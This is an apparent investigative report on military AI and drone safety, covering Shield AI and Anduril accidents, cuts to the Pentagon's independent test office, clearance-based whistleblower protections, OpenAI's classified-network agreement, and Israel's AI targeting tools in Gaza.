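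### The second finger injury

The most troubling reports about a startup concern Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically. In April 2024, its propeller partly amputated three fingers of a US Navy sailor who was helping it land. The company then added new landing gear and warning stickers, and changed the drone so that it could launch and land without a person's help (DroneXL (2026)). Fortune reported that the accident reduced Shield AI's revenue that year, which gave the company a financial reason to prevent another.

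On May 12, 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official on a boat off Texas. Shield AI blamed "a violation of established safety procedures," not "a product defect," but didn't say which procedure was violated. Romania's defense ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault. *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (Jeans), the Reuters report that revealed the injury, draws on company and legal documents and interviews with 21 former employees, executives and investors.

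Jeans also reported that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet in 18 months. Shield AI didn't comment on that number. It said its customers had experienced only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025, and that V-BATs had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If those hours include the company's own flights, its fleet had at least 2.8 crashes per 1,000 hours over the 18 months, and probably more, because the 18,000 hours cover a longer period. That rate includes tests and training, so it doesn't predict how often a customer's drone will crash.

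Jacob Miller, a former product manager at Shield AI, alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns and that it falsified or removed data from accident reports to make the drone look better. He also alleges that it told the Greek military a drone was flying itself when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says his claims lack merit, and no court had ruled on them when Reuters reported them. Other people told Reuters that at least three employees who raised concerns had been fired or had left. If Miller's claims are true, they matter more than the number of crashes, because engineers can't learn from a crash if someone has changed the record.

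On June 29, Shield AI published a longer defense, *V-BAT* (2026), in which Jeff Mabry, the program's new head, wrote that "people are empowered to speak up, and we listen." He pointed out that a mishap can be minor damage that staff quickly repair, and reported that the company had passed every government safety audit. An audit can confirm that procedures exist, but not that a junior employee feels safe stopping a flight. Mabry also counted over 13,000 missions and an average of more than ten "flight operations" a day since 2019. Over that period, 13,000 missions average only about five a day, so the company must count missions and operations differently.

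The Pentagon seemed comfortable with the risk. When asked about the larger X-BAT's reliance on V-BAT technology, a spokesperson cited the department's mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale." So the Pentagon, as well as investors, is pushing startups to hurry. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* quotes one leader as saying that the biggest risk with NGC2 was "not moving fast enough."

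### Schedule pressure at a rocket factory

WIRED's investigation of Anduril contains the most direct evidence about how a startup's working conditions affect safety. It covers rocket motors and drone production rather than AI software, but the same company, under the same leaders, makes both. The magazine interviewed 37 current and former employees and contractors. Anduril declined to answer the magazine's questions in detail and said the reporting relied too heavily on former employees.

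In early 2025 an igniter misfired at Anduril's factory in McHenry, Mississippi, and burned the hand of an engineer whose previous job was at an outdoor gear company. His team had not analyzed the hazards of the task or required a safety shield, and his gloves weren't rated for fire. Three people said investigators had told staff that schedule pressure may have contributed, though one of the three disputed that it was a significant cause. Anduril then bought better gloves and made other safety improvements. Nobody quoted in the article blamed the engineer's background, and a missing hazard analysis would endanger an experienced engineer too.

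Employees also described heavy turnover. Dozens of people, including several engineering leaders, left the Atlanta drone factory soon after a new executive took over. In McHenry, Anduril dismissed the head of production in July 2025, and the replacement left within months. Two people said it became difficult to give managers bad news without fear of retaliation. In Atlanta, the company tested Altius so often that engineers sometimes hadn't processed the data from one test before the next, which takes away much of the benefit of frequent testing.

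An Anduril rocket motor exploded during a test in McHenry, Mississippi, on June 26, 2026. Nobody was hurt, and most of the damage was to the test stand. According to The Next Web's *A rocket motor blew up at Anduril’s Mississippi test site* (2026), Anduril's chief operating officer called the explosion routine and posted photographs, though the company had confirmed it only after WIRED asked. Three people familiar with the work couldn't recall another test ending that way in recent years. An explosion on a test stand with everyone at a safe distance is much less worrying than a burned hand. Such accidents aren't limited to startups either, since an explosion hit a Northrop Grumman factory in 2025.

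Since WIRED's article, Anduril has won a production contract for its uncrewed fighter jet. It had none in March, but it and its competitor General Atomics both won contracts in June (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Six other companies are competing to develop the aircraft's autonomy software for the Air Force.

### The F-35's software

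Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter shows that an established contractor with generous government funding can also deliver late and faulty software. In 2024 GAO reported that software for a major computer upgrade was late and unstable. Some test pilots had to restart their radar and electronic warfare systems in flight. The Pentagon had stopped accepting upgraded jets in July 2023. A year later it began accepting them again with unfinished software that was at first suitable only for training.

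GAO found in a 2025 review that Lockheed had delivered all 110 of its 2024 jets late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The government still paid the company hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to reward good performance. A wider set of improvements was at least five years late and $6 billion over its original budget.

By the standard applied to Anduril, having to restart a radar during a test flight is excusable, because tests are meant to find faults. The delays are harder to excuse, because pilots who don't receive a working jet have to keep flying an older one. The contracts don't fully explain the delays either. The government has paid for much of the development on a cost-plus basis, but Lockheed builds the jets largely under fixed-price contracts with incentives, and those deliveries were also late.

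The F-35 isn't a fair measure of which kind of company is more careful. It carries a pilot and costs many times as much as a V-BAT, so a crash rate that might be tolerable for the drone would be disastrous for the jet. The public also knows more about the F-35's faults because Congress has GAO review the program regularly, while Anduril's problems have mostly come out through leaks and anonymous employees.

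### Is it good engineering to fail a lot?

Anduril wrote in its reply to the 2025 reports that "we do fail … a lot." It said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that a handful of failures is therefore weak evidence about the company. Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, argues that explosions are better on a test range than on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped the United States build weapons faster than the Soviet Union. Albergotti likewise thinks Anduril is doing very well if its worst problem is that products sometimes fail in tests.

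They are right about tests designed to find a product's limits. A team that never crashes a prototype may be flying it too gently, and will probably leave faults for soldiers to discover. Delay can also harm troops if they go without a drone that could have protected them. Anthony Di Stasio, a former Pentagon official who oversaw a grant to the McHenry factory, regarded its troubles as "normal growing pains."

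But this argument covers only some of the incidents. A sailor accidentally lost parts of three fingers, and soldiers already had the drones that failed in Ukraine. Testing to failure also depends on keeping people out of danger, recording what happened and fixing the cause before trying again. Reporters found alleged lapses in all three. In July 2025, two Shield AI employees, one of whom had brought his young son, flew a small plane near a V-BAT drone to test whether it could detect other aircraft. It didn't detect the plane, and they had to steer away from it.

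The evidence supports criticism of specific safety practices, but not the broader claim that startups are reckless. Many of the reported test failures look like ordinary development, and Anduril appears to have fixed several quickly. The accounts of ignored warnings, missing hazard checks and unread test data are more serious because they describe failures of safety culture. Fast growth could make such failures more likely by leaving new employees with few experienced colleagues to learn from. But we can't tell from these accounts how common the problems are, because reporters choose what to investigate and former employees with complaints are easier to find than contented ones.

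### What would settle the argument

Better data could distinguish a company that learns from its failures from one that merely has a lot of them.

| Measure | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 1,000 flight hours, by version | Whether a product gets safer as its designers learn | Some total hours and some accidents, rarely for the same period |
| Repeat accidents with the same cause | Whether fixes work | A few cases, mostly through reporters |
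| Turnover among test and safety staff | Whether knowledge is leaving | Anecdotes, and headcount estimates that don't isolate these jobs |
| Injuries per hour worked | Whether factories protect their staff | Annual injury totals that many factories must report to the federal government |
| Independent test results | Whether the company's own claims hold up | Occasional leaked memos and summaries |

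Public incident databases don't fill these gaps. One entry, the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), has AI-generated text and records that accidents happened, but not how many hours the boats had run without one. A company that tests in secret could also look safer in such a database than one that posts its crashes online, as Anduril did in 2025 with a video of its new Omen drone.

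Even a good accident rate is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions behind it. If a company's drone crashes ten times in 1,000 hours of calm weather and ten times in the next 1,000 hours of storms and jamming, the drone has probably improved. The same numbers would show no improvement if the weather and the cause of the crashes had stayed the same. The rate is most useful for comparing two companies that attempt the same task under the same conditions.

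The Army may already have such a comparison. Anduril and Lockheed Martin spent nearly a year building rival versions of NGC2 for the Army, which could count the serious faults in each version, measure how long each company took to fix them, and count how many came back. It could publish those figures without revealing the faults themselves. They would cover only one contest between two companies, but they would allow a far fairer comparison of a startup with a large contractor than a crashed drone and a late fighter jet do.

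## Who checks the systems, and are they free to object?

The Pentagon's independent test office, which checks major weapons before troops depend on them, had 45 authorized civilian posts in January 2026, about half as many as in May 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cut. Low pay and slow clearances didn't cause it, but they will affect how fast the office can recover. With fewer independent testers, the Pentagon has to rely more on the military services, AI companies' cleared staff and engineers willing to report a fault. Many of those engineers would lose their jobs if they lost their clearances.

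### What the test office does

Operational testing means trying a system in realistic conditions, with ordinary users, before the military fields it. The services run most of these tests themselves. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the test plans for the most important programs, judges whether the results support the conclusions, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armored vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

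The office's value comes from its independence, since program managers and contractors both want their system to pass. William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "You need to keep people honest" (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, 2025).

Independent testers often find serious problems. In fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged 4 of 11 systems effective in combat conditions and 3 of 13 suitable, meaning reliable, safe and practical to operate, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Over the previous nine years, about half met each standard. The 2025 sample is too small to show that weapons are getting worse. In 10 of its 28 evaluations that year, the office didn't have enough data for a full judgment.

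### Why AI needs unusual testers

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a tester can compare them with what the program does. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, and training it twice on the same examples can produce two different models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore tells testers to examine the data as well as the finished system.

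The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third set with the testers, who keep the fourth to themselves. The fourth set must contain none of the examples in the other sets, resemble real operations, and include unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs. Otherwise a model could pass by doing well on cases its developers had already seen.

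Building that last set takes statistical skill. To be 95% confident that a model mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher less than once in 1,000 times, a tester needs about 3,000 independent images of ambulances, even if the model never makes the mistake. This is because a model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 3,000 images (0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). If the model makes one mistake, the tester needs about 4,750 images. 3,000 frames of one ambulance from one drone flight provide little more evidence than a single image, because the frames aren't independent.

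The tester also has to understand soldiers, because the manual calls for measuring whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it goes wrong. Testing has to continue after fielding, because new sensors or enemy tactics can make a model less accurate. Each test team must include experts in AI, learning models and data.

Few people have all these skills. In 2022 the Pentagon's head of AI testing told DefenseScoop that the department had always been short of test experts, and that needing AI expertise as well made the problem harder. LaPlante said of the test office's contractors, "These are people you can't just grab off the street."

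The manual, as issued in December 2024, doesn't cover generative AI, which includes the language models now on classified networks. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The test office planned to add both once test methods matured, so it needed its most inventive people when the cuts began.

### The May 2025 order

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an order dated May 27, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save over $300 million a year. In a separate statement, the Pentagon said it wanted to place more trust in the services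 and combat commands.

There is some case for a smaller office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who valued its work, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense." He also called its oversight burdensome. But he praised the contractors' rare skills, and the order removed the contractors before the office could show which ones it needed.

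GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed the results of the order. Its appendix lists authorized civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
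| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) attributes the 126 figure to GAO's briefing slides. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians at the time of the order.

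Two directorates that the office abolished may account for the 37 posts missing from GAO's table, but nobody has confirmed that. The total of 89 is the safer baseline because GAO broke it down by the same areas on all three dates. The office had 49% fewer posts in January 2026 than before the order if the starting total was 89, or 64% fewer if it was 126.

Cyber and space testing have recovered most of their posts, while land warfare has 5 of its original 19. One of the abolished directorates handled emerging technologies, along with policy and strategic initiatives, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's table doesn't list AI separately, so it doesn't show how many AI testers left.

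### What the office can no longer do well

The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They described a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radar and radios. A tester who doesn't understand jamming might approve a plan that flies a drone only where satellite navigation works, and so miss the vulnerability to jamming that Anduril's Ghost drones showed in Ukraine.

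Ending the contracts also made it hard for the office's remaining staff to get the Pentagon's raw test results for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed that data. The staff also lost some of the secure workspace that even testers with the right clearance and expertise need to open classified files, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

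The number of programs the office oversees fell 35%, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some of the 92 programs no longer needed oversight because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled or merged them. The office dropped a chemical weapons detector, for example, because its development had stabilized. But the workload still grew, from about 3.0 programs per authorized civilian post to 3.8 by January 2026.

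The staff worry most about programs on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, which lets the Pentagon skip some of the usual steps. They told GAO that the services might use it to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, though it credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes. It didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault, but these faults are hard to find, so the lack of a confirmed case a year after the cuts isn't very reassuring.

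Outsiders have also lost an easy way to check. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official said that adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from them. The concern is real, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But federal law requires an unclassified version of the annual report. The watchdog group POGO also found that the files were still on the site on August 17 and only the links were gone, so the reports had become harder for citizens to find but were not hidden from a determined spy.

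### Why rebuilding will be slow

The test office's losses came from Hegseth's decision that the Pentagon should accept less independent testing in exchange for speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, meaning that a weapon delivered late also endangers troops. The losses were part of the wider staff cuts at the Pentagon. They were not caused by testers leaving for Anduril or getting tired of waiting for clearances, so they are not evidence that low pay drives testers away.

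Pay and clearances affect the office's recovery. An AI expert who joins as a civil servant is normally subject to the federal pay ceiling. Contractors had offered a way around this because the research centers that employed them don't use the civil service pay scale. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, estimated that the order would remove "maybe 250 testers," most of whom must have been contractors. Restoring only the civilian posts would leave much of that expertise missing.

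If the office chooses an AI researcher without a clearance, hiring and vetting would take about ten months, based on recent government averages. Someone already cleared could start much sooner, but defense companies want that person too.

Congress has pushed for the office to recover. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. A separate measure required the office to report on how the reorganization had affected its testing, but the office missed the deadline and still hadn't reported by May 2026. In June, it was studying its workforce and workload.

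Adding people won't fix everything. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies, including one that testers help plan a program from the beginning. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven. According to the August letter, it had carried out none of them.

### What can AI companies' own staff see and stop?

The people who know most about a commercial AI model usually work for the company that made it. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks. The networks are at Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

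The companies agreed to "lawful operational use," but the Pentagon released few other terms. It was unclear whether all eight already had permission to run on the networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked for the full contracts and an explanation of how the Pentagon checks the accuracy of targeting information that AI produces. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which hadn't yet released a model to the public.

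OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February and added limits on domestic surveillance in March. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cleared engineers will help the government use the models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop." The models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls and updates. The company argues that this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make other high-stakes automated decisions.

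Screening software, company-run models and cleared researchers are stronger safeguards than a written policy alone. The software can block a request immediately, and a company that runs its own models can fix a fault without asking the Pentagon to install an update. A cleared researcher might also see failures that never appear in commercial use, such as a model misreading military abbreviations.

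A researcher checking a military AI system may not see enough to judge how it is being used. Suppose an analyst asks a model to rank 40 vehicles by how closely they match a description. The request could look the same in a training exercise as an hour before an airstrike. A clearance doesn't entitle the researcher to know which it is, because access still depends on need-to-know. Even a researcher who reads every request might never learn whether the top-ranked vehicle was a missile launcher or a bus.

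Restricting the model to the cloud also leaves a gap. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. The restriction makes some uses much harder, but a model in a data center can still propose targets to an officer who approves each one in five seconds. Because a person would formally be in control, this use might not violate the company's limits.

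It is also unclear what the researchers can stop. OpenAI can change its safety software and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms, but its description gives individual researchers no power to halt a particular operation. There is good reason to be cautious about giving them that power, since few people would want an OpenAI employee to switch off a system while troops were under fire. A workable compromise might let cleared researchers suspend a use during testing and require a quick review by a senior officer once the system is in the field.

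OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon permits "all lawful purposes." It prohibits using the models to direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or policy requires human control, so the strength of that limit depends on those rules. OpenAI argues that today's rules will still apply under the contract even if the Pentagon later relaxes them. Anthropic refused to accept a similar standard without explicit exceptions and lost its place as a supplier. Executives at other companies will remember that when their own researchers object.

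Company researchers are better suited to advising than to inspecting. They know the model well and can earn far more than a government tester, but their employer wants to keep the customer, and many of them own shares in the company. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET who used to advise the Pentagon, welcomed the May agreements partly because users could compare several companies' models. She also wanted training in automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Comparing models could expose some mistakes that one company's staff miss, but not those that all the models share.

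### When a job depends on a clearance

If an engineer at a defense company raises a concern, a hostile manager can fire them, as at any other company. In cleared work, the manager can also take them off the program, which ends their access to it, or have the company report unfavorable information about them to the government. Contractors must report such information, so it can be hard to tell a proper report from a malicious one. An engineer who loses their clearance can't hold any cleared job, while one who is only fired can look for another.

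The courts offer little help to people who are refused a clearance. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance, largely because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints about dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board could check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was justified. The majority reasoned that the executive branch should judge whether someone is likely to betray secrets, unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

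In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court applied the reasoning from Egan's case, which did not involve whistleblowing, to an employee who said his agency had suspended his clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing. It held that the board could not examine the agency's motives for the suspension. Retaliation through the clearance system is therefore harder for an engineer to challenge than a firing.

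President Obama tried to close this gap in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19. It forbids officials to use a clearance decision to punish someone for lawfully reporting wrongdoing, and it requires agencies to have a process for reviewing complaints. A person who loses that review can ask for another by a panel of three inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct within agencies. The panel can recommend restoring the clearance, but the head of the agency makes the final decision. Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018, but it did not let people sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

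Protection from being fired depends on who employs the engineer and which agency the work is for.

| Person | Main protection | Can they take a firing to court? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, usually after going to the board |
| Employee of an ordinary Pentagon contractor | Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code | Yes, after complaining to the inspector general |
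| Employee of an intelligence agency or its contractor | Directive 19 and intelligence whistleblower law | Generally no |

These categories can divide people who work on the same product. NGA, which has supplied Maven's computer vision, is an intelligence agency, but the Pentagon's AI office, which now runs the platform, is not. If two contractor engineers, one working for NGA and one for the AI office, were fired for reporting the same flaw in Maven, only the second could sue their employer. Few engineers are likely to know this when they accept a job.

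### Where a classified concern can go

An engineer with a classified concern can usually take it to a manager, the company's security officer or the government official who oversees the contract, if that person has the necessary access. The Pentagon inspector general's hotline accepts classified complaints over classified networks. Members of Congress and their cleared staff can also hear some concerns, though the engineer has to follow security rules. Sharing the classified details with a journalist, an uncleared colleague or even an uncleared lawyer can be a crime.

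A 1998 law gives intelligence workers, including contractors, a special route to Congress for an "urgent concern." The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, which is fast enough for Congress to learn of a problem before a system is fielded. But the law covers serious abuses, violations and deficiencies in intelligence activities, and it excludes differences of opinion about policy, so an engineer who thinks the Pentagon shouldn't automate targeting at all would probably not qualify.

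Ordinary technical doubts are harder to classify. The contractor law protects people who report, among other things, gross mismanagement, a violation of rules related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." An engineer who can show that a model labels one ambulance in 50 as a missile launcher has a strong case. An engineer who only thinks the test plan is too short has a weaker one, even though longer testing may be what would reveal such an error before it is too late.

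Clear test rules would help engineers object. If a contract requires a test set that the developers have never seen, and a manager secretly gives it to them, an engineer can report a violation instead of a difference of opinion. Because the 2024 manual leaves out generative AI, engineers working on language models have fewer such rules to cite.

### What happens to people who complain

The best-known figures on reprisals in classified work come from an unfinished review by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, which Kevin Poulsen of The Daily Beast reported on in 2018. The review covered 190 cases of alleged reprisal at six agencies, which had ruled for the whistleblower in only one. That case took 742 days, longer than an engineer's two-year term in the Tech Force program.

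Some of the 189 people whose complaints failed may not have been telling the truth. Others may have lost their jobs for good reasons, or complained about things the law doesn't cover. But agencies were judging complaints against themselves, and a fair system would probably find more than one valid case in 190. The figures are also old and cover intelligence workers of every kind, so nobody can say how often military AI engineers suffer reprisals.

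The Pentagon's inspector general has also been slow. In a 2019 review, GAO found that about 85% of the office's investigations into reprisal and misconduct by senior officials had missed their deadlines. The investigations generally met quality standards, but the delays could still hurt an engineer who needs a quick resolution.

More recent changes may discourage complaints. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. That September, Hegseth announced an overhaul of the complaint system and promised to end frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints. Dismissing weak complaints quickly could free investigators for serious ones. But an engineer who fears losing a clearance has reason to want anonymity, and may need to complain again if the first report leads to no action.

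### The SentinelOne order

A cleared worker can also lose access because of someone else's conduct. On April 9, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's civilian cyber defense agency. Trump had fired him in 2020 after he publicly vouched for the security of that year's election. The order also suspended, pending a review, clearances held by people at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked.

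SentinelOne said the order affected fewer than ten employees and that it expected little effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the matter on his own. The order covered the other employees only because they worked for the same company as Krebs. Whistleblower law was little use to them, because it protects people who report wrongdoing.

The company could absorb the loss because most of its work was commercial. A 20-person startup that worked only on classified AI might have had to close. Its founders would have good reason not to hire a prominent critic of the government, and employees might press one another to keep quiet. The order is one case, and it concerned an election rather than a weapon, so it can't show how often this happens. It does show that a clearance can depend on politics as well as on an engineer's own reliability.

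### Does fear for a clearance keep engineers quiet?

One argument is that clearances discourage engineers from objecting. An engineer who reports a fault may protect thousands of soldiers but personally bears most of the risk, which grows with how much of their career depends on a clearance. A commercial engineer at Google can sign a public letter and look for another job, but a cleared engineer who described a classified flaw in such a letter could go to prison.

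People in cleared work do object. Four sailors warned in writing that the Navy's drone boats could kill someone, and an Army technology official called an early version of NGC2 a very high risk. Their complaints carried weight because they had seen the systems themselves. Many people in defense also feel a duty to the troops, which may outweigh their fear of a bad performance review. Raising a problem privately can get it fixed without showing an enemy where a weapon is weak.

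But those objectors worked for the government, and the public knows about them because their warnings came out. Engineers at contractors may be in a weaker position, as the disputed firings at Shield AI suggest. People who kept quiet left no record. Nobody appears to have measured whether cleared engineers report faults less often than uncleared engineers doing similar work, so the claim that clearances silence people is plausible but unproven.

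The claim that the protected channels are enough is weaker. They may work for someone with proof of a specific danger and enough savings to wait two years for a ruling, but they are much less useful to an engineer who has only a suspicion three weeks before a system is deployed. That engineer mostly needs an independent tester with the right clearance who can run the doubtful case and record the result. Handing over a test case is a normal part of the job and doesn't require accusing anyone of misconduct.

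## Do countries with different rules get different builders?

Israel, Britain, China and South Korea recruit the people who build military AI in different ways, but all four seem to have trouble finding or keeping experts. Israel drafts young programmers, so it doesn't have to outbid technology companies for them. Britain pays some specialists extra and has repaired a vetting service that was failing in 2022. China buys much of its military AI from private companies, and South Korea relies partly on career officers who change jobs often.

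### Israel drafts its programmers

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) can recruit talented 18-year-olds without matching company salaries because most Jewish Israelis have to serve for two or three years. It selects some of the most promising for technology units such as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. The Times of Israel's *IDF battles to keep its finest from defecting to private sector* describes how these soldiers train intensively, then develop and use new technology in secret jobs. The military screens them before they start, but the wait costs it far less than it costs an American contractor paying an idle engineer.

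Pay starts to matter when compulsory service ends. In the same article, which is several years old, retired general Giora Eiland said the army had "a very real problem" because it couldn't compete with private salaries. He knew of a recent Unit 8200 veteran with several job offers at around 30,000 shekels a month, then about $7,800. In JNS's *A whole new model is needed for retaining IDF career soldiers*, a critic of the army's career system said that officers in computing and cyber gain experience and "jump to the private sector." He thought officers in other fields had the bigger problem, because they may have to leave at 35 or 40 without a pension or a marketable skill.

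The IDF has considered ways to keep its technologists longer. One older plan, reported by Ynetnews, would have let outstanding officers work at a private company for two years and then return, or spend one day a week there. Another would have extended their compulsory service, as the air force does with pilots, who serve until they are 28. Some intelligence officials feared a longer obligation would deter the best candidates.

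More officers of all kinds have been leaving. Israel Hayom's *The existential threat beyond Iran* (2026) gives IDF figures showing that 543 majors left voluntarily in 2025, up 27% from 428 in 2023. The figures don't separate technologists from infantry officers, and three years of war probably explain much of the increase. Ben Kimon (2026), in *אחרי שלוש שנות מלחמה* ("After Three Years of War"), reported in December that the IDF had a 3.25 billion shekel benefits package to keep career soldiers and was also planning breaks between postings, more flexible careers and chances to study.

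A wider shortage of soldiers could make it harder to staff technology units. In August 2026 the IDF was 12,000 soldiers short and was sending more troops into combat roles (Yehoshua, 2026, *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers*). By November the shortage was about 15,000 (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis*). Meanwhile, the IDF is setting up a branch for AI and autonomous warfare, which will oversee robotic systems on land, at sea and in the air (Swan, 2026, *Robotics wars*). The branch will presumably try to recruit some of the same conscripts.

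### How Unit 8200 built and checked its targeting tools

Unit 8200's best-known AI work is software that helps choose targets in Gaza. Its former commander, Yossi Sariel, published a book under a pen name in 2021 calling for a machine that could process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of possible targets, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). A Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald reported that he championed one such tool, the Gospel, which combines hundreds of predictive algorithms.

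Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four tools that the IDF has used in Gaza. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracks when a target reaches a particular place, and the fourth tool uses phone data to monitor evacuations.

The most detailed claims about checking concern Lavender. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army approved it for wide use after staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that about 90% of the people it marked were connected to Hamas. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 men as possible targets. If the sample's error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 had no connection to Hamas.

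The true number could be higher or lower, partly because the criteria changed. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the newspapers' sources alleged that Unit 8200 loosened Lavender's search settings in the first weeks of the war. A sample taken before such a change is weak evidence of the model's accuracy afterward. The unit would have had to draw a new sample after each change, and the published accounts don't establish whether it did.

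A person was supposed to review each recommendation before an attack. One source told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and served as a "rubber stamp," according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. At that pace, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. An army in a hurry has a reason to prefer the shorter review, but 20 seconds isn't long enough to check whether someone else is now using a phone.

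The IDF disputes this account. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, and an intelligence official told the Post that an officer has to approve any recommendation. In a statement quoted by Ynetnews, the IDF said the tools have "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process." Software that combines scattered evidence could well prevent some mistakes that a tired analyst would make.

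Some of the doubts came from inside the military. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Post found that senior officers had argued over the quality of AI-generated intelligence and whether anyone was examining the recommendations closely enough. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) argues that the tools rely on criteria that are probably biased and that nobody can properly scrutinize. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, concludes that the IDF has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to the systems.

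These critics worry about how commanders set the criteria, how quickly they wanted targets and how much time they gave reviewers. None of them blames low pay or slow clearances. Israel can put some of its best young programmers on a project, but that doesn't help much if a commander accepts a 20-second check. Conscripts may find it hard to object because they are young and junior, although they will soon leave and don't depend on the army for a career. Nobody seems to have studied which of these matters more.

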